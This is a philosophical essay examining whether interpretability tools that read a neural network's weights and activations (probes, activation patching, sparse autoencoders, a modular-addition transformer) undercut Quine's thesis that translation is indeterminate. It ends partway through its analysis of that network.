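# Whether access to a neural network's internals answers Quine's argument that translation is indeterminate

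## Quine's argument and what can be read from a neural network

The indeterminacy of translation is the thesis that two complete schemes for translating a language can each fit all the facts about its speakers and still conflict, and that nothing makes either one correct. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued for it in *Word and Object* (1960) by imagining a linguist who must translate an unknown language solely from its speakers' behavior. The linguist produces a translation manual, which pairs every sentence of the foreign language with an English sentence.

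A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, using numbers set by training. Anyone who has a copy can read all of those numbers and change any of them. People who study networks do something like translation when they propose an English gloss for a pattern of numbers, such as "the subject of this sentence is plural". Quine's linguist cannot look inside the speaker's head, so people who can inspect a network seem to have exactly the facts that Quine left out. Whether those facts help them translate depends on what his argument relies on.

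### The linguist and the rabbit

Quine uses the term "radical translation" for translating a wholly unknown language without a dictionary, an interpreter or a related language. In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and a linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess.

The linguist cannot test her guess very well by waiting for more remarks. Suppose that three native sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer one sentence at a time, so her notes will not show that a man who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". She has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Even recognising assent takes some guesswork. If "Evet" and "Yok" seem to mean yes and no, but she does not know which is which, she can repeat a speaker's own remarks back to him. If he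 mostly answers "Evet", it probably means yes.

Quine uses these materials to build a behavioural substitute for meaning, which he calls stimulus meaning. The affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the class of all stimulations that would prompt him to assent to it. The negative stimulus meaning is the class that would prompt him to dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of the two. A stimulation is a pattern of light on the eyes, lasting up to some fixed number of seconds (the full version adds the other senses). A stimulation σ prompts assent if there is some other stimulation σ′ such that the speaker would dissent if given σ′ and then asked, and would assent if then given σ and asked again. This test excludes irrelevant stimulations for a sentence such as "Someone is away tracking a giraffe", to which an informed speaker will assent all day whatever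 is in front of him. The classes contain stimulations rather than objects such as rabbits because a good fake rabbit can prompt assent, and a real one in poor light may not.

"Gavagai" and "Rabbit", taken as whole sentences, have roughly the same stimulus meaning. This is an ordinary hypothesis, which the linguist can support with evidence and could be wrong about. The difficulty arises in translating "gavagai" as a word. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a rabbit stage, meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life. The same patterns of light go with all three, so "There's a rabbit", "There's an undetached rabbit part" and "There's a rabbit stage" share one stimulus meaning. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

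### From sentences to words

To translate sentences that she cannot test one by one, the linguist divides the speech she has heard into short recurring parts, treats these as words, and guesses at English equivalents for the words and for the ways of combining them. Quine calls these guesses analytical hypotheses. The resulting sentence translations should agree with those already established from stimulus meaning. They should also preserve the roles of the native expressions for "not", "and" and "or", which the linguist can identify from patterns of assent. Sentences that speakers accept come what may should be translated into English sentences that we accept come what may, and sentences that share a stimulus meaning for a speaker should be translated into English sentences that share one for us. These constraints all apply to whole sentences, and more than one way of translating the individual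 words can satisfy them.

Quine argues that asking the speaker another question would not settle what "gavagai" refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example in which the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is the same as that gavagai. If the speaker says "Evet", gavagais would seem to be whole rabbits, since an ear and a foot are different parts. Quine replies that the question already contains an analytical hypothesis, because the linguist has translated some native expression as "is the same as". A second linguist can translate that expression differently and adjust the rest of the translation to compensate.

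| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| The expression in the linguist's question | is the same as | belongs to the same rabbit as |
| Answer when she points to an ear and a foot of one rabbit | yes | yes |
| Answer when she points to two rabbits | no | no |

Asking "one gavagai or two?" would require similar adjustments to the numerals and the plural. Quine holds that these devices depend on one another, so a translator who changes one can compensate in the others. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor pressed more elaborate versions of the objection, and Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway answered that further compensation always restores the fit, though the translations become stranger. Quine does not count strangeness against a translation manual. He thinks a linguist who prefers "rabbit" because short words usually name conspicuous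 wholes is following a sensible working rule, but he warns against mistaking such a rule for a law about how the natives speak.

Quine's case still has a gap, because he never produced two complete rival manuals for a real language. He pointed out that this would take an entire second project of translation, started from nothing. He argues instead from how little the possible evidence constrains translation, so a reader who suspects that the compensating adjustments must eventually fail has no complete example to check.

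### Words and whole sentences

The two manuals in the table assign different referents to a word but the same truth values to sentences, which is called indeterminacy of reference. Quine came to think this indeterminacy could be proved trivially with proxy functions, which swap every object for another and adjust every predicate to match.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* distinguishes this from the indeterminacy of whole sentences, which Quine also called holophrastic indeterminacy. In the holophrastic kind, rival manuals translate the same sentence into English sentences that differ in overall import and might even differ in truth value. Nobody can give a short example, because such manuals must diverge across the whole language.

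Quine argues for his second thesis, that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate, by considering scientific theories. Suppose that theories A and B agree about everything that anyone could observe but differ about what lies behind it. Two linguists who both believe A match all of a speaker's observation sentences with English ones. The first then credits him with theory A and the second with theory B, and both translations fit all the stimulus meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a good manual must preserve the links among sentences, by which accepting one makes a speaker likelier to accept another, as well as the links between sentences and stimulations. It is far from obvious that two conflicting manuals could do both. Quine eventually called this second thesis a "conjecture". It is less well supported than his claim about words, though it would matter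 more if it were true.

Indeterminacy means that there is no right answer to discover, rather than that we lack the evidence to discover it. Noam Chomsky objected that linguistics is in no worse a position than physics, where theories also go beyond the data. Quine replied from the physicalism of his later work, on which translation remains undetermined even when all the truths about nature are fixed.

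### What an investigator of a network has

Quine allows the linguist two kinds of data: the forces that strike the surface of the speaker's body and the speaker's observable behaviour. A network's inputs and outputs are the counterparts of these. Unlike a field linguist, an investigator of a network can return it to exactly the same state before each query, so she can run the two-step test in the definition of stimulus meaning.

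The investigator also has access to the network's internals. A network's weights are its learned parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the values it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, matches these with two ways of holding a belief. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a network would encode a standing belief like that in its weights. A judgement someone is making now would correspond to activations. If the developer shares the training data, the investigator can look up what shaped the weights. She can also intervene by changing a weight or an activation and running the network again. Chalmers calls the study of inputs and outputs alone behavioural interpretability, and the study of the internals mechanistic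 interpretability.

A network's raw numbers explain very little. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) could be written out as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers have therefore built tools for finding structure in the numbers.

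A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations. In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know whether a layer with three units carries the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. She records the layer's activations for four sentence openings.

| Opening | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
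| The dog | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| The child | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| The dogs | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The children | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Training might produce the rule in the last column, which subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, ignores unit 3, and outputs "plural" if the result is above zero. For the new opening "The birds", with activations 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, the probe computes 0.5 and correctly outputs "plural".

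This result shows that the researcher can recover grammatical number from the layer, but not that the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough apparatus could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond still would not represent the word. A probe can also detect some other property that happened to accompany plurality in the training sentences.

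An intervention can also test whether the network uses the values that the probe reads. The researcher swaps the values of units 1 and 2 for "The dogs", which lowers the probe's score from 0.5 to −0.5, and then lets the network continue. If it now writes "barks" instead of "bark", those two values affect which verb form it writes. According to Millière and Buckner, Giulianelli and colleagues did a similar experiment on a real model in 2018. They used a probe to find the activations associated with subject-verb agreement, and modifying these activations improved the model's performance on an agreement task.

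Cruder interventions, called ablations, switch units off. A more precise one, activation patching, copies a value from one run into another. For example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". She repeats the Germany prompt, but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the France prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component holds information that helps to produce the answer. Researchers repeat this for many components to try to trace circuits, the chains of operations inside a network that carry out a particular task.

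Probes can detect only what a researcher has thought to look for. To find what else is there, researchers look for features. A feature is a direction or unit in the space of activations that they treat as standing for one thing. In the small example, "unit 1 up, unit 2 down" is a candidate feature for plurality. Single units often make poor features because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A network can have many more features than units, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. This is called superposition.

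A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network used to undo this packing. It takes a list of activations, say a thousand numbers, and rewrites it as a sum of directions from a much larger dictionary, which may hold tens of thousands. It is trained to reproduce the original list closely while using only a few directions at a time. This procedure doesn't attach meanings to the directions. Someone has to look at the texts on which a direction is active and write a label for it, much like the linguist who heard "Gavagai" and wrote "Rabbit".

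### Two premises about behaviour

In *Word and Object*, Quine has two separate grounds for limiting his linguist to behaviour. The evidential premise, which he introduces when describing the linguist's data, is that a translator may use only behaviour as evidence. The constitutive premise is that meaning consists in nothing beyond dispositions to behave, whatever else anyone can observe. In the preface, he reasons that because people learn language from publicly available cues, there is no justification for comparing meanings except in terms of dispositions to respond openly to what others can also observe. Three decades later, in *Pursuit of Truth*, he wrote more bluntly that there is "nothing in linguistic meaning beyond what is to be gleaned from overt ..." (quoted in Decock 2010, *Quine's Antimentalism in Linguistics*).

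Quine's definition of stimulus meaning includes one remark about looking inside the speaker's head, and that remark belongs with the constitutive premise. He calls looking inside inappropriate "even if feasible", because the linguist is interested in the usage that society has taught the speaker, not in his peculiar neural wiring or the private history of his habits. A neural network's weights and training data record something close to that wiring and history.

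One can hold either premise without the other. In *Quine's Naturalism and Behaviorisms*, Cheng (2018) distinguishes evidential behaviourism about meaning from stronger versions that forbid a theory of meaning to mention anything except behaviour. In an example Cheng borrows from Gilbert Harman, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has passed. Behaviour could be evidence for meaning in the same way that the trail is evidence for the proton, even though meaning is something other than behaviour. Cheng argues that Quine's respect for natural science supports nothing stronger than this evidential behaviourism.

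An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* notes that a disposition to assent is a physical state, presumably of the brain. A brain scan could therefore be good evidence of what a speaker is disposed to say, even if meaning something consisted only in having such dispositions.

Philosophers had relaxed the premise that an interpreter has only behaviour as evidence well before anyone applied it to language models. Donald Davidson kept the premise for his "radical interpreter" in 1973, but David Lewis, replying in 1974, assumed that we know all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system and asked what Karl believes, desires and means, given those facts. Chalmers treats Lewis's problem as a forerunner of the attempt to read a network's beliefs and goals from its internals.

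A network's internals might remove the evidential premise, the constitutive premise, or both. They would remove the evidential premise if they supplied facts that ruled out some of the translation manuals that fit the network's behaviour. To remove the constitutive premise, facts about how the network produces its outputs would also have to be facts about what its states mean. A follower of Quine can accept all the facts about how the outputs are produced and still deny that they are facts about meaning.

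## A translator who can see the speaker's brain

Suppose Quine's linguist can record every nerve cell in the speaker's body, knows how the cells connect, and can calculate what the whole system would do in any situation. She no longer has to ask "Gavagai?" on a hundred occasions, because she can work out how he would answer on each. She can also trace the steps between his seeing a rabbit and his saying "Gavagai."

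Calculating the speaker's answers from his brain does not help the translator against Quine. Quine already claims that rival translation manuals fit everything speakers are disposed to say, including their answers to questions nobody will ever ask. Seeing the brain can help her only if what the words mean depends on the steps that produce an answer as well as the answer itself.

### What Quine expected from neurology

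Quine's behaviourism was compatible with brain science. *Mental States are like Diseases* (Verhaegh) reconstructs his view from his lectures, interviews and unpublished papers. On this view, behaviour shows that someone is in a mental state, but the nervous system explains both the state and the behaviour. Quine compared mental states to diseases, which a doctor can recognise by their symptoms while the cause is still unknown. Physiologists may later find the cause, or they may find that a supposed disease, such as "the vapors", has no single cause and isn't a disease at all. *Against Mystery* (1993) similarly describes Quine's behaviourism as a placeholder for physiological explanations.

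He did not expect neurologists to find a separate mechanism for each thought. Whenever someone thinks about Vienna, he is in some bodily state, but probably no single mechanism operates on all of those occasions and only those. The linguist could therefore identify the state that went with one remark about a rabbit, but she would have to rely on what people said and did to know which other states to count as thoughts about rabbits. This is a guess about how brains work, and someone might find a group of cells that fires whenever a rabbit is in view and at no other time. But an undetached rabbit part is in view on exactly the same occasions, so the linguist could not use the timing of the firing to choose between the two manuals.

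Quine wrote that a psychologist may or may not be a behaviourist, but "in linguistics one has no choice". Critics said that indeterminacy was a consequence of his behaviourism, and some of them added that this reduced his behaviourism to absurdity. In *Pursuit of Truth* he accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

Quine's behaviourism about language is milder than the name suggests. Raatikainen (2005), in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, points out that Quine accepts inborn learning mechanisms and lets the linguist use blushing, stammering, running away and local rites as evidence, as well as assent and dissent. Quine insists on behavioural evidence because people learn a language by watching and correcting one another. A brain scan plays no part in that process, so he does not think it could reveal a meaning that the process left open.

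### "No fact of the matter"

Quine also had an answer that does not mention behaviour. In "Things and Their Place in Theories" (1981) and related texts, he uses physics to explain the phrase "no fact of the matter". There is no fact of the matter between two translation manuals if they are compatible with all the same distributions of physical states. He could not explain the phrase by calling translations neither true nor false, because he rejects truth-value gaps.

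This definition lets Quine treat translation differently from physics. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* illustrates the difference with two theories of the universe. In one, the universe has a centre and bodies change size as they move. In the other, it has no centre, and a different geometry compensates, so no possible observation could tell the theories apart. The theories still disagree about the physical states of the world, and only one is compatible with the actual states. Quine would say there is a fact about which one, even if nobody can ever discover it. By contrast, he thinks two manuals that translate "gavagai" differently don't disagree about any physical state.

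The speaker's nerve cells are made of particles too, so if two manuals are physically equivalent, no scan of his brain could decide between them. But the definition does not settle whether any two conflicting manuals are physically equivalent. Quine has to show that separately, and his arguments fall short in two ways.

One shortfall of Quine's arguments is that they show, at best, that several manuals fit speakers as they actually are. Physical equivalence also requires the manuals to succeed or fail together under every other arrangement of the physical world, including those in which people use their words quite differently. Two manuals could both fit everything that speakers in fact do, yet only one might fit if the speakers' habits were different, just as two curves can pass through the same ten points and separate at the eleventh. Proxy functions don't solve this problem, because they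 too are fitted to how people actually use their sentences.

Quine could repair this by saying that indeterminacy requires only that both manuals be compatible with the world as it actually is. Most of his commentators understand him this way anyway, and the thesis would still be radical enough for his purposes.

This repair does not fix the other shortfall, which matters more to a linguist with a scanner. The actual world includes the speaker's brain, but Quine compares manuals only with behaviour. To get from "both manuals fit all the behaviour" to "both manuals fit all the physical facts", he needs to assume that physiology bears on translation only through behaviour, and he does assume this. He was optimistic that descriptions of physiological mechanisms would one day replace talk of dispositions. Facts about those mechanisms would then help to decide whether a translation was correct,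 but only because they were facts about what the speaker was disposed to do. Quine's definition in terms of physics therefore depends on the constitutive premise, that meaning consists only in dispositions to behave.

The definition also conflicts with the way Quine uses physicalism elsewhere. He states physicalism as the claim that nothing differs without some physical difference, and he uses almost the same formula to define "no fact of the matter". If the formula is a definition, physicalism is true by definition, and Quine can't use it against someone who believes in further, irreducible facts about meaning. That person will say that two manuals can be physically equivalent although only one is correct. If the formula is a substantive claim about the world, Quine needs another definition of "no fact of the matter".

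*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* suggests a way to defend Quine. He uses "physics" for whichever science identifies the basic states whose rearrangement makes up everything that happens. If immaterial souls took part in events, physicists would have to include souls in their theories. Physicalism in this sense rules out nothing in advance, not even basic states of meaning, so Quine would still have to show that there are none.

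Late in his career Quine said that physicalism was irrelevant to whether translation is indeterminate. Raatikainen quotes his remark that one can "wallow in the rankest mentalistic ontology" without affecting indeterminacy. Quine said there that it matters only that linguistic meaning is a function of observable behaviour in observable circumstances.

### Reference as a pairing of words

*Quine's Indeterminacy* (George, 2014) explains why Quine would not accept that there is a connection between "gavagai" and rabbits to find in the speaker's brain. On George's reading, Quine thinks that a claim about what a foreigner's word refers to is only a claim about how to pair his words with ours. To say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is to say that a satisfactory translation manual pairs it with "rabbit". We tend to think of reference instead as a relation in nature, like that between a father and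 his child, which holds whether or not anybody can detect it. If reference were like that, finding several hypotheses that fit all the behaviour would show only that behaviour is poor evidence, and a brain scan might supply better evidence.

George separates this view from indeterminacy. Someone could agree that claims about reference are claims about pairing words and still think only one pairing is correct. Quine argues at length that many pairings are correct, but he mostly takes the view of reference for granted.

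That view leads to an odd difference between other people's words and one's own. Quine says that a neighbour's word "rabbit" could correctly be translated in several ways, but that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. John Searle argued in 1987 that this was absurd, because a speaker knows that he means rabbits and not rabbit parts, so there must be a fact about meaning that his behaviour does not determine. George replies on Quine's behalf that "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivial when said in one's own language, like "'London' denotes London", and that a serious question about reference arises only when someone translates one language into another, even if the first is one he used to speak.

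George's reply clears Quine of contradicting himself. It doesn't show that Searle is wrong to think there is more to meaning than a pairing of words, because Quine assumed that there isn't. If a neurologist claimed to have found what "gavagai" refers to, Quine couldn't point to a mistake in her data, but she would be using "refers" for a relation he doesn't believe in.

George also argues that Quine's account of the evidence is circular. A manual has to fit the speaker's assents and dissents, so Quine needs a way to say what assent is without first choosing a manual. He cannot define it as inner agreement, because nobody can observe that. Repeating a speaker's remarks back to him is a good way to find a gesture that is probably assent, but it doesn't explain what makes the gesture assent. If assent is whatever a correct manual translates as "Yes", then the manual helps determine the evidence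 that is supposed to test it.

Seeing the speaker's brain does not get a translator out of the circle. Quine once tried a similar approach, suggesting that assent be identified with a set of active fibres in the muscles, including the muscles of speech. George objects that people can rarely see one another's muscle fibres, and that Quine himself dismissed the idea that one person's nerves match another's. Quine also wanted an account of meaning that did not depend on human anatomy, and had asked what we would do when we got to Mars. A neural network raises the same problem as a Martian, because it has no muscles or nerves in common with its users. An investigator might find an activation that always precedes the output "yes", but she could label it assent only if she had already translated "yes".

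### Is linguistics worse off than physics?

Chomsky objected in 1969 that linguists go beyond their data just as physicists do, and his objection is stronger when the linguist can see the brain. According to The New York Review of Books, he once compared calling psychology a behavioural science to calling physics a science of meter readings. Physicists use meter readings as evidence for something else, and Chomsky thinks linguists use speech as evidence for structures in the mind. *Determinacy of Translation* extends the comparison with an imagined case in which space switches from Newtonian to Einsteinian geometry whenever anyone makes a measurement. No observation strictly rules this out, but nobody concludes that space has no definite geometry.

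*Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (Peterson, 1984) traces how the argument usually continues. Quine's defenders say that there are facts that make a physical theory true or false, whether or not we can know them, but no facts that make a translation right or wrong. Critics reply that linguists study the facts about translation. The defenders answer that linguistics is full of appeals to meanings, which are what is in dispute.

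A brain scan could break this deadlock if it gave linguists a reason, independent of any assumptions about meaning, to choose one translation over another. Cheng gives a general reason to expect this, which is that a linguist can reasonably reject a hypothesis about meaning because it conflicts with a well-supported theory in another field, even if no behaviour counts against it. Suppose neurologists established that people store words for whole animals and words for parts of animals in separate systems, and that "gavagai" belonged to the system for wholes. A linguist would then have a reason to prefer "rabbit". Quine could reply that the neurologists had to translate the words before they could sort them into "wholes" and "parts". He would be right if they had used the words' meanings to find the two systems. If they had found the systems through anatomy and only later compared them with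 translations, he would need to rely on the constitutive premise and say that the match between anatomy and translation, though interesting, has no bearing on which translation is correct.

Michael Friedman replied to Quine in 1975 while accepting physicalism. Raatikainen reports that Friedman appealed to the causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because of the causal links between them. These links are physical but aren't facts about what the speaker is disposed to say, so they might single out one translation manual when behaviour does not. Roger Gibson, a leading interpreter of Quine, conceded that a plausible theory of this kind would undermine Quine's thesis, but denied that there was one.

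Raatikainen's own objection starts from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Two people who know no chemistry live on planets that look alike. On one planet the lakes contain water, and on the other they contain a different liquid that nobody there could tell from water. The two people have the same dispositions to use the word "water", but their words refer to different substances. Quine can accept this if he denies that meaning fixes reference. Raatikainen thinks this reply is unacceptable, because two sentences could then have the same meaning even if one was true and the other false.

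If Raatikainen is right, the constitutive premise is false, but his argument doesn't help the linguist with the scanner much. The two speakers' brains can be wired in the same way, and their words differ because of the lakes, so she would have to study their surroundings as well as their brains. Raatikainen grants that his objection does not prove translation determinate, only that it leaves less room for indeterminacy. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* also treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree, and concludes that the degree is probably not very high.

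### Beliefs as sets of brain configurations

In *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* (1974), Darmstadter tried to refute Quine with an argument about brain states. He assumes that, for any sentence S, the belief that S is a set of brain configurations, and that anyone whose brain is in one of those configurations believes that S. A belief mapping B assigns such a set, B(S), to every sentence S. Darmstadter also assumes that to understand a language is to have a brain configuration of a certain general kind, which he calls an assent mechanism. A belief mapping is acceptable if, for some assent mechanism, speakers who have it generally assent to S when, and only when, their brains are in one of the configurations in B(S).

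Indeterminacy would then arise if two speakers, X and Y, seemed to share a language but had different assent mechanisms, with the mapping B₁ fitting X's and B₂ fitting Y's. Both would assent to "The ice is safe", but X's configuration would be in B₁'s set for that sentence and not in B₂'s, while Y's would be in B₂'s set and not in B₁'s. Y would not believe what he says according to B₁, X would not according to B₂, and neither mapping would be more correct than the other.

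Darmstadter argues that this situation would not last, because X and Y would make mistakes about each other. He thinks people predict what others will do by imagining that they agree to the same sentences and asking what they would do. X would walk onto the ice if he agreed that it was safe, so he expects Y to do the same. But Y's brain is in a different configuration, and people whose brains are in that configuration may walk round the pond.

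| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Brain configuration | c₁ | c₂ |
| Assents to "The ice is safe" | yes | yes |
| Configuration is in B₁'s set for the sentence | yes | no |
| Configuration is in B₂'s set for the sentence | no | yes |
| Action, if the configurations lead to different behaviour | walks onto the ice | walks round the pond |
| Action, if they lead to the same behaviour | walks onto the ice | walks onto the ice |

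X might try to correct his mistake by finding out what else Y believes. Perhaps Y also agrees to "Thin people fall through safe ice", which would explain his detour. Darmstadter proves that no amount of such information makes the two mappings agree. The sentences Y would agree to are those whose sets under B₂ contain c₂, so c₂ is in the overlap of those sets. One of these sentences is "The ice is safe", whose set under B₁ does not contain c₂, so the overlap of the B₁ sets does not contain it either. Even when X knows everything Y would agree to, he places Y in a group of configurations that leaves out Y's actual one. Darmstadter concludes that speakers would gradually come to share one assent mechanism to predict one another better.

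He extends the argument to two languages by considering bilinguals. Suppose a foreign sentence could be translated as either of two very different English sentences, S₁ and S₂. One bilingual, X, has learned to translate it as S₁, and another, Y, as S₂. When Y agrees to the foreign sentence, X assumes that Y would also agree to S₁. If Y wouldn't, X's predictions about Y go wrong. A community of bilinguals would do better if everyone settled on the same translation.

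The proof about overlapping sets is valid, but it does not establish the failures of prediction that Darmstadter needs. It shows that X has the wrong group of configurations in mind, but it doesn't show that people in those configurations act differently from Y. In the last row of the table, c₁ and c₂ lead to the same action, and X predicts Y perfectly. Quine's rival interpretations are supposed to fit everything that speakers are disposed to do, so Quine can say that his cases belong in that row. Darmstadter himself claims only to have made his conclusion somewhat probable.

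The bilinguals do not fill the gap. They have a good reason to agree on a translation, but Darmstadter allows that they could agree on either X's or Y's. He also accepts that neither S₁ nor S₂ is the real translation before they agree. Their choice is therefore a convention, and Quine never denied that translators adopt conventions.

The argument is stated in terms of brain configurations, but it also relies surprisingly little on facts about the brain. The evidence that X has misunderstood Y is that Y walks round the pond, which is behaviour. If the linguist scanned both men, she would see that c₁ and c₂ were different, but she would still have to decide which of them was the belief that the ice is safe. That means choosing between B₁ and B₂, which is the problem of translation again, with brain configurations in place of foreign sentences.

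### Karl and the neural network

Lewis's interpreter, unlike Davidson's, knows all the physical facts about Karl, the person being interpreted, and may also use whatever we know about people in general. Lewis wants the interpreter to state what Karl believes and desires, both as Karl would put it and as we would. He noted that nobody actually faces this task, since nobody has that much information about a person.

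Chalmers adds a version for AI systems, which he calls computational interpretation. It starts from a system's algorithm, its computational states and relevant facts about its environment, and tries to find the system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it is raining or wanting to win a game. This version is closer to a task that investigators could actually carry out, because they can know nearly all the computational facts.

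| Interpreter | Facts allowed | What the interpreter tries to find |
|---|---|---|
| Quine's linguist | stimulations and behaviour | a translation manual |
| Davidson's interpreter | behaviour | beliefs, desires and meanings |
| Lewis's interpreter | all physical facts about Karl, and general knowledge of persons | beliefs, desires and meanings |
| Chalmers's interpreter of a network | structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs, history and relevant environment | propositional attitudes |

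More facts alone do not produce an interpretation. Chalmers says that an investigator also needs a theory of when a state has a particular content, and that nobody has a complete one. Existing theories appeal mainly to what a state carries information about or how the system uses it. Lewis relied on general principles about persons, and later on the idea that some properties are more natural than others and so easier to mean. These theories and principles connect the physical facts to meanings, and Quine would dispute that connection rather than the facts.

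The evidential premise therefore does not apply to a translator who can read a network's weights and activations, because she has more than behaviour to go on. But the constitutive premise is a claim about what meaning is, so she cannot refute it just by collecting more facts about the network. A follower of Quine also cannot support it by pointing out that linguists usually have only behaviour to work with, and needs an argument that would still hold if they had more evidence.

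### Learning from public cues

Quine's main argument for the constitutive premise is about how people learn to speak. Raatikainen reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Someone who understands a language knows what its expressions mean, so meanings are what competent speakers know.
2. People can learn this only from the way others observably use the expressions, because nobody is born knowing a language and nobody is telepathic.
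3. An expression's meaning therefore contains nothing beyond its observable use.
4. Conflicting manuals can fit all observable use.
5. Nothing else about meaning is left over to make one of those manuals correct.

Raatikainen does not present this as a strict proof, and neither did Quine. The weak point is the step from how people learn meanings to what meanings contain, because a learner can end up with more than her lessons gave her. Quine himself describes such a case in his Kant Lectures of 1980, which Verhaegh cites. Other people teach a child the word "anxiety" by using it when she looks anxious or is in a threatening situation. After a few such lessons, she notices a similar feeling at other times and calls that anxiety too, even if she shows no outward sign of it.

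Saying "I'm anxious" is observable behavior, as Quine can point out, but her teachers never observed the state that prompts her to say it. She extends the word according to which states her nervous system treats as similar, and a scan could reveal that. Quine accepts that learners have inborn tendencies of this sort. Raatikainen notes that the more of them there are, the less room is left for indeterminacy.

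The purpose of language provides a better case for the constitutive premise. People understand one another well enough without looking at one another's nerve cells. If the meaning of a word depended on details of wiring that never affected what anyone did, two friends could talk happily for fifty years and mean different things by every word. That would be strange, which is some reason to leave wiring out of the meanings of shared words. It is less reason to deny that wiring could settle which interpretation of a speaker's thoughts is right, since people can get along without knowing everything about each other.

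Part of the argument from learning applies to a language model. The text it learns from is public, because people wrote it for one another. In ordinary training, a program compares the model's prediction with the next piece of the text and scores the difference. Two networks with different internals but identical predictions would get identical scores. The program uses the internals to calculate how to change each weight, which no parent can do with a child, but only the output determines whether there is an error to correct.

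Other parts of Quine's argument do not carry over to a network trained only on text. A child and her teacher can both see the rabbit when one of them says "rabbit", but the network receives only the word. Quine's linguist starts from sentences like "Gavagai", which she can match with what is happening around the speaker, and the network has no such sentences. If meaning is limited to what public cues can settle, the network's words would be even less determinate in meaning than a child's.

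Quine said that a learner has only public cues because people have no inborn language and no telepathy. He was right about people, but networks can have something close to both. A developer can copy a trained network's weights into a new network, which then has all of the first one's abilities without any training. Developers can also edit weights directly, or train one network to reproduce another's activations.

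A more basic difference is that an investigator of a network often wants to interpret its activations rather than its words. A follower of Quine can say that the English words a network writes mean whatever their public use allows. But activations are not expressions in a shared language, and the network did not learn when to produce them by being shown how others produced theirs. Quine said he insisted on behaviourism in linguistics because of how people learn language, so his argument gives him no reason to say that an activation's content consists in behaviour. That doesn't show that an activation has one definite content. Proxy functions could still assign it several, since they work by reassigning referents and do not depend on how anyone learns a language.

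## A network that adds modulo 113 and the renumbering it cannot rule out

Researchers understand a few small neural networks almost completely. If reading a network's internals can ever show what a term refers to, despite Quine's proxy functions, it should do so for these networks. The best known of them adds numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. After 112 the count returns to 0, so 100 + 20 = 7.

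Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. The network's input is "a b =", where a and b are each one of 113 number tokens. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the others. It quickly memorised the training pairs and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right too.

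The network receives no information about the size or order of the numbers. Each token switches on one of 113 separate inputs, and before training the input for 3 is no more closely connected to the input for 4 than to the input for 90.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds numbers by turning them into angles:

1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number n sits at an angle of n × k × 360/113 degrees. At frequency 14, for example, 3 sits at about 133.8 degrees and 4 at 178.4. The network stores each position as the cosine and sine of its angle.
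2. It combines the two positions into a new one, whose angle is the sum of the two angles. This uses the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. For 3 and 4 the new angle is 312.2 degrees.
3. It compares the new position with the position of every possible answer, by computing the cosine of the angle between them. The number 7 sits at 312.2 degrees, so the angle between them is zero and the cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have.
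4. It does all this at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results.

A single frequency would be unreliable because some wrong answers are very close to the right one. For 3 + 4, the wrong answer 15 is only about 3 degrees away from the right answer, 7, at frequency 14. Other frequencies put the two numbers far apart, as the following calculation shows. It weights all five frequencies equally, while the real network weights them only roughly equally.

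| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The researchers have several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. A sum of cosines at the five frequencies accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of just one of the five frequencies explains at least 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's activation.

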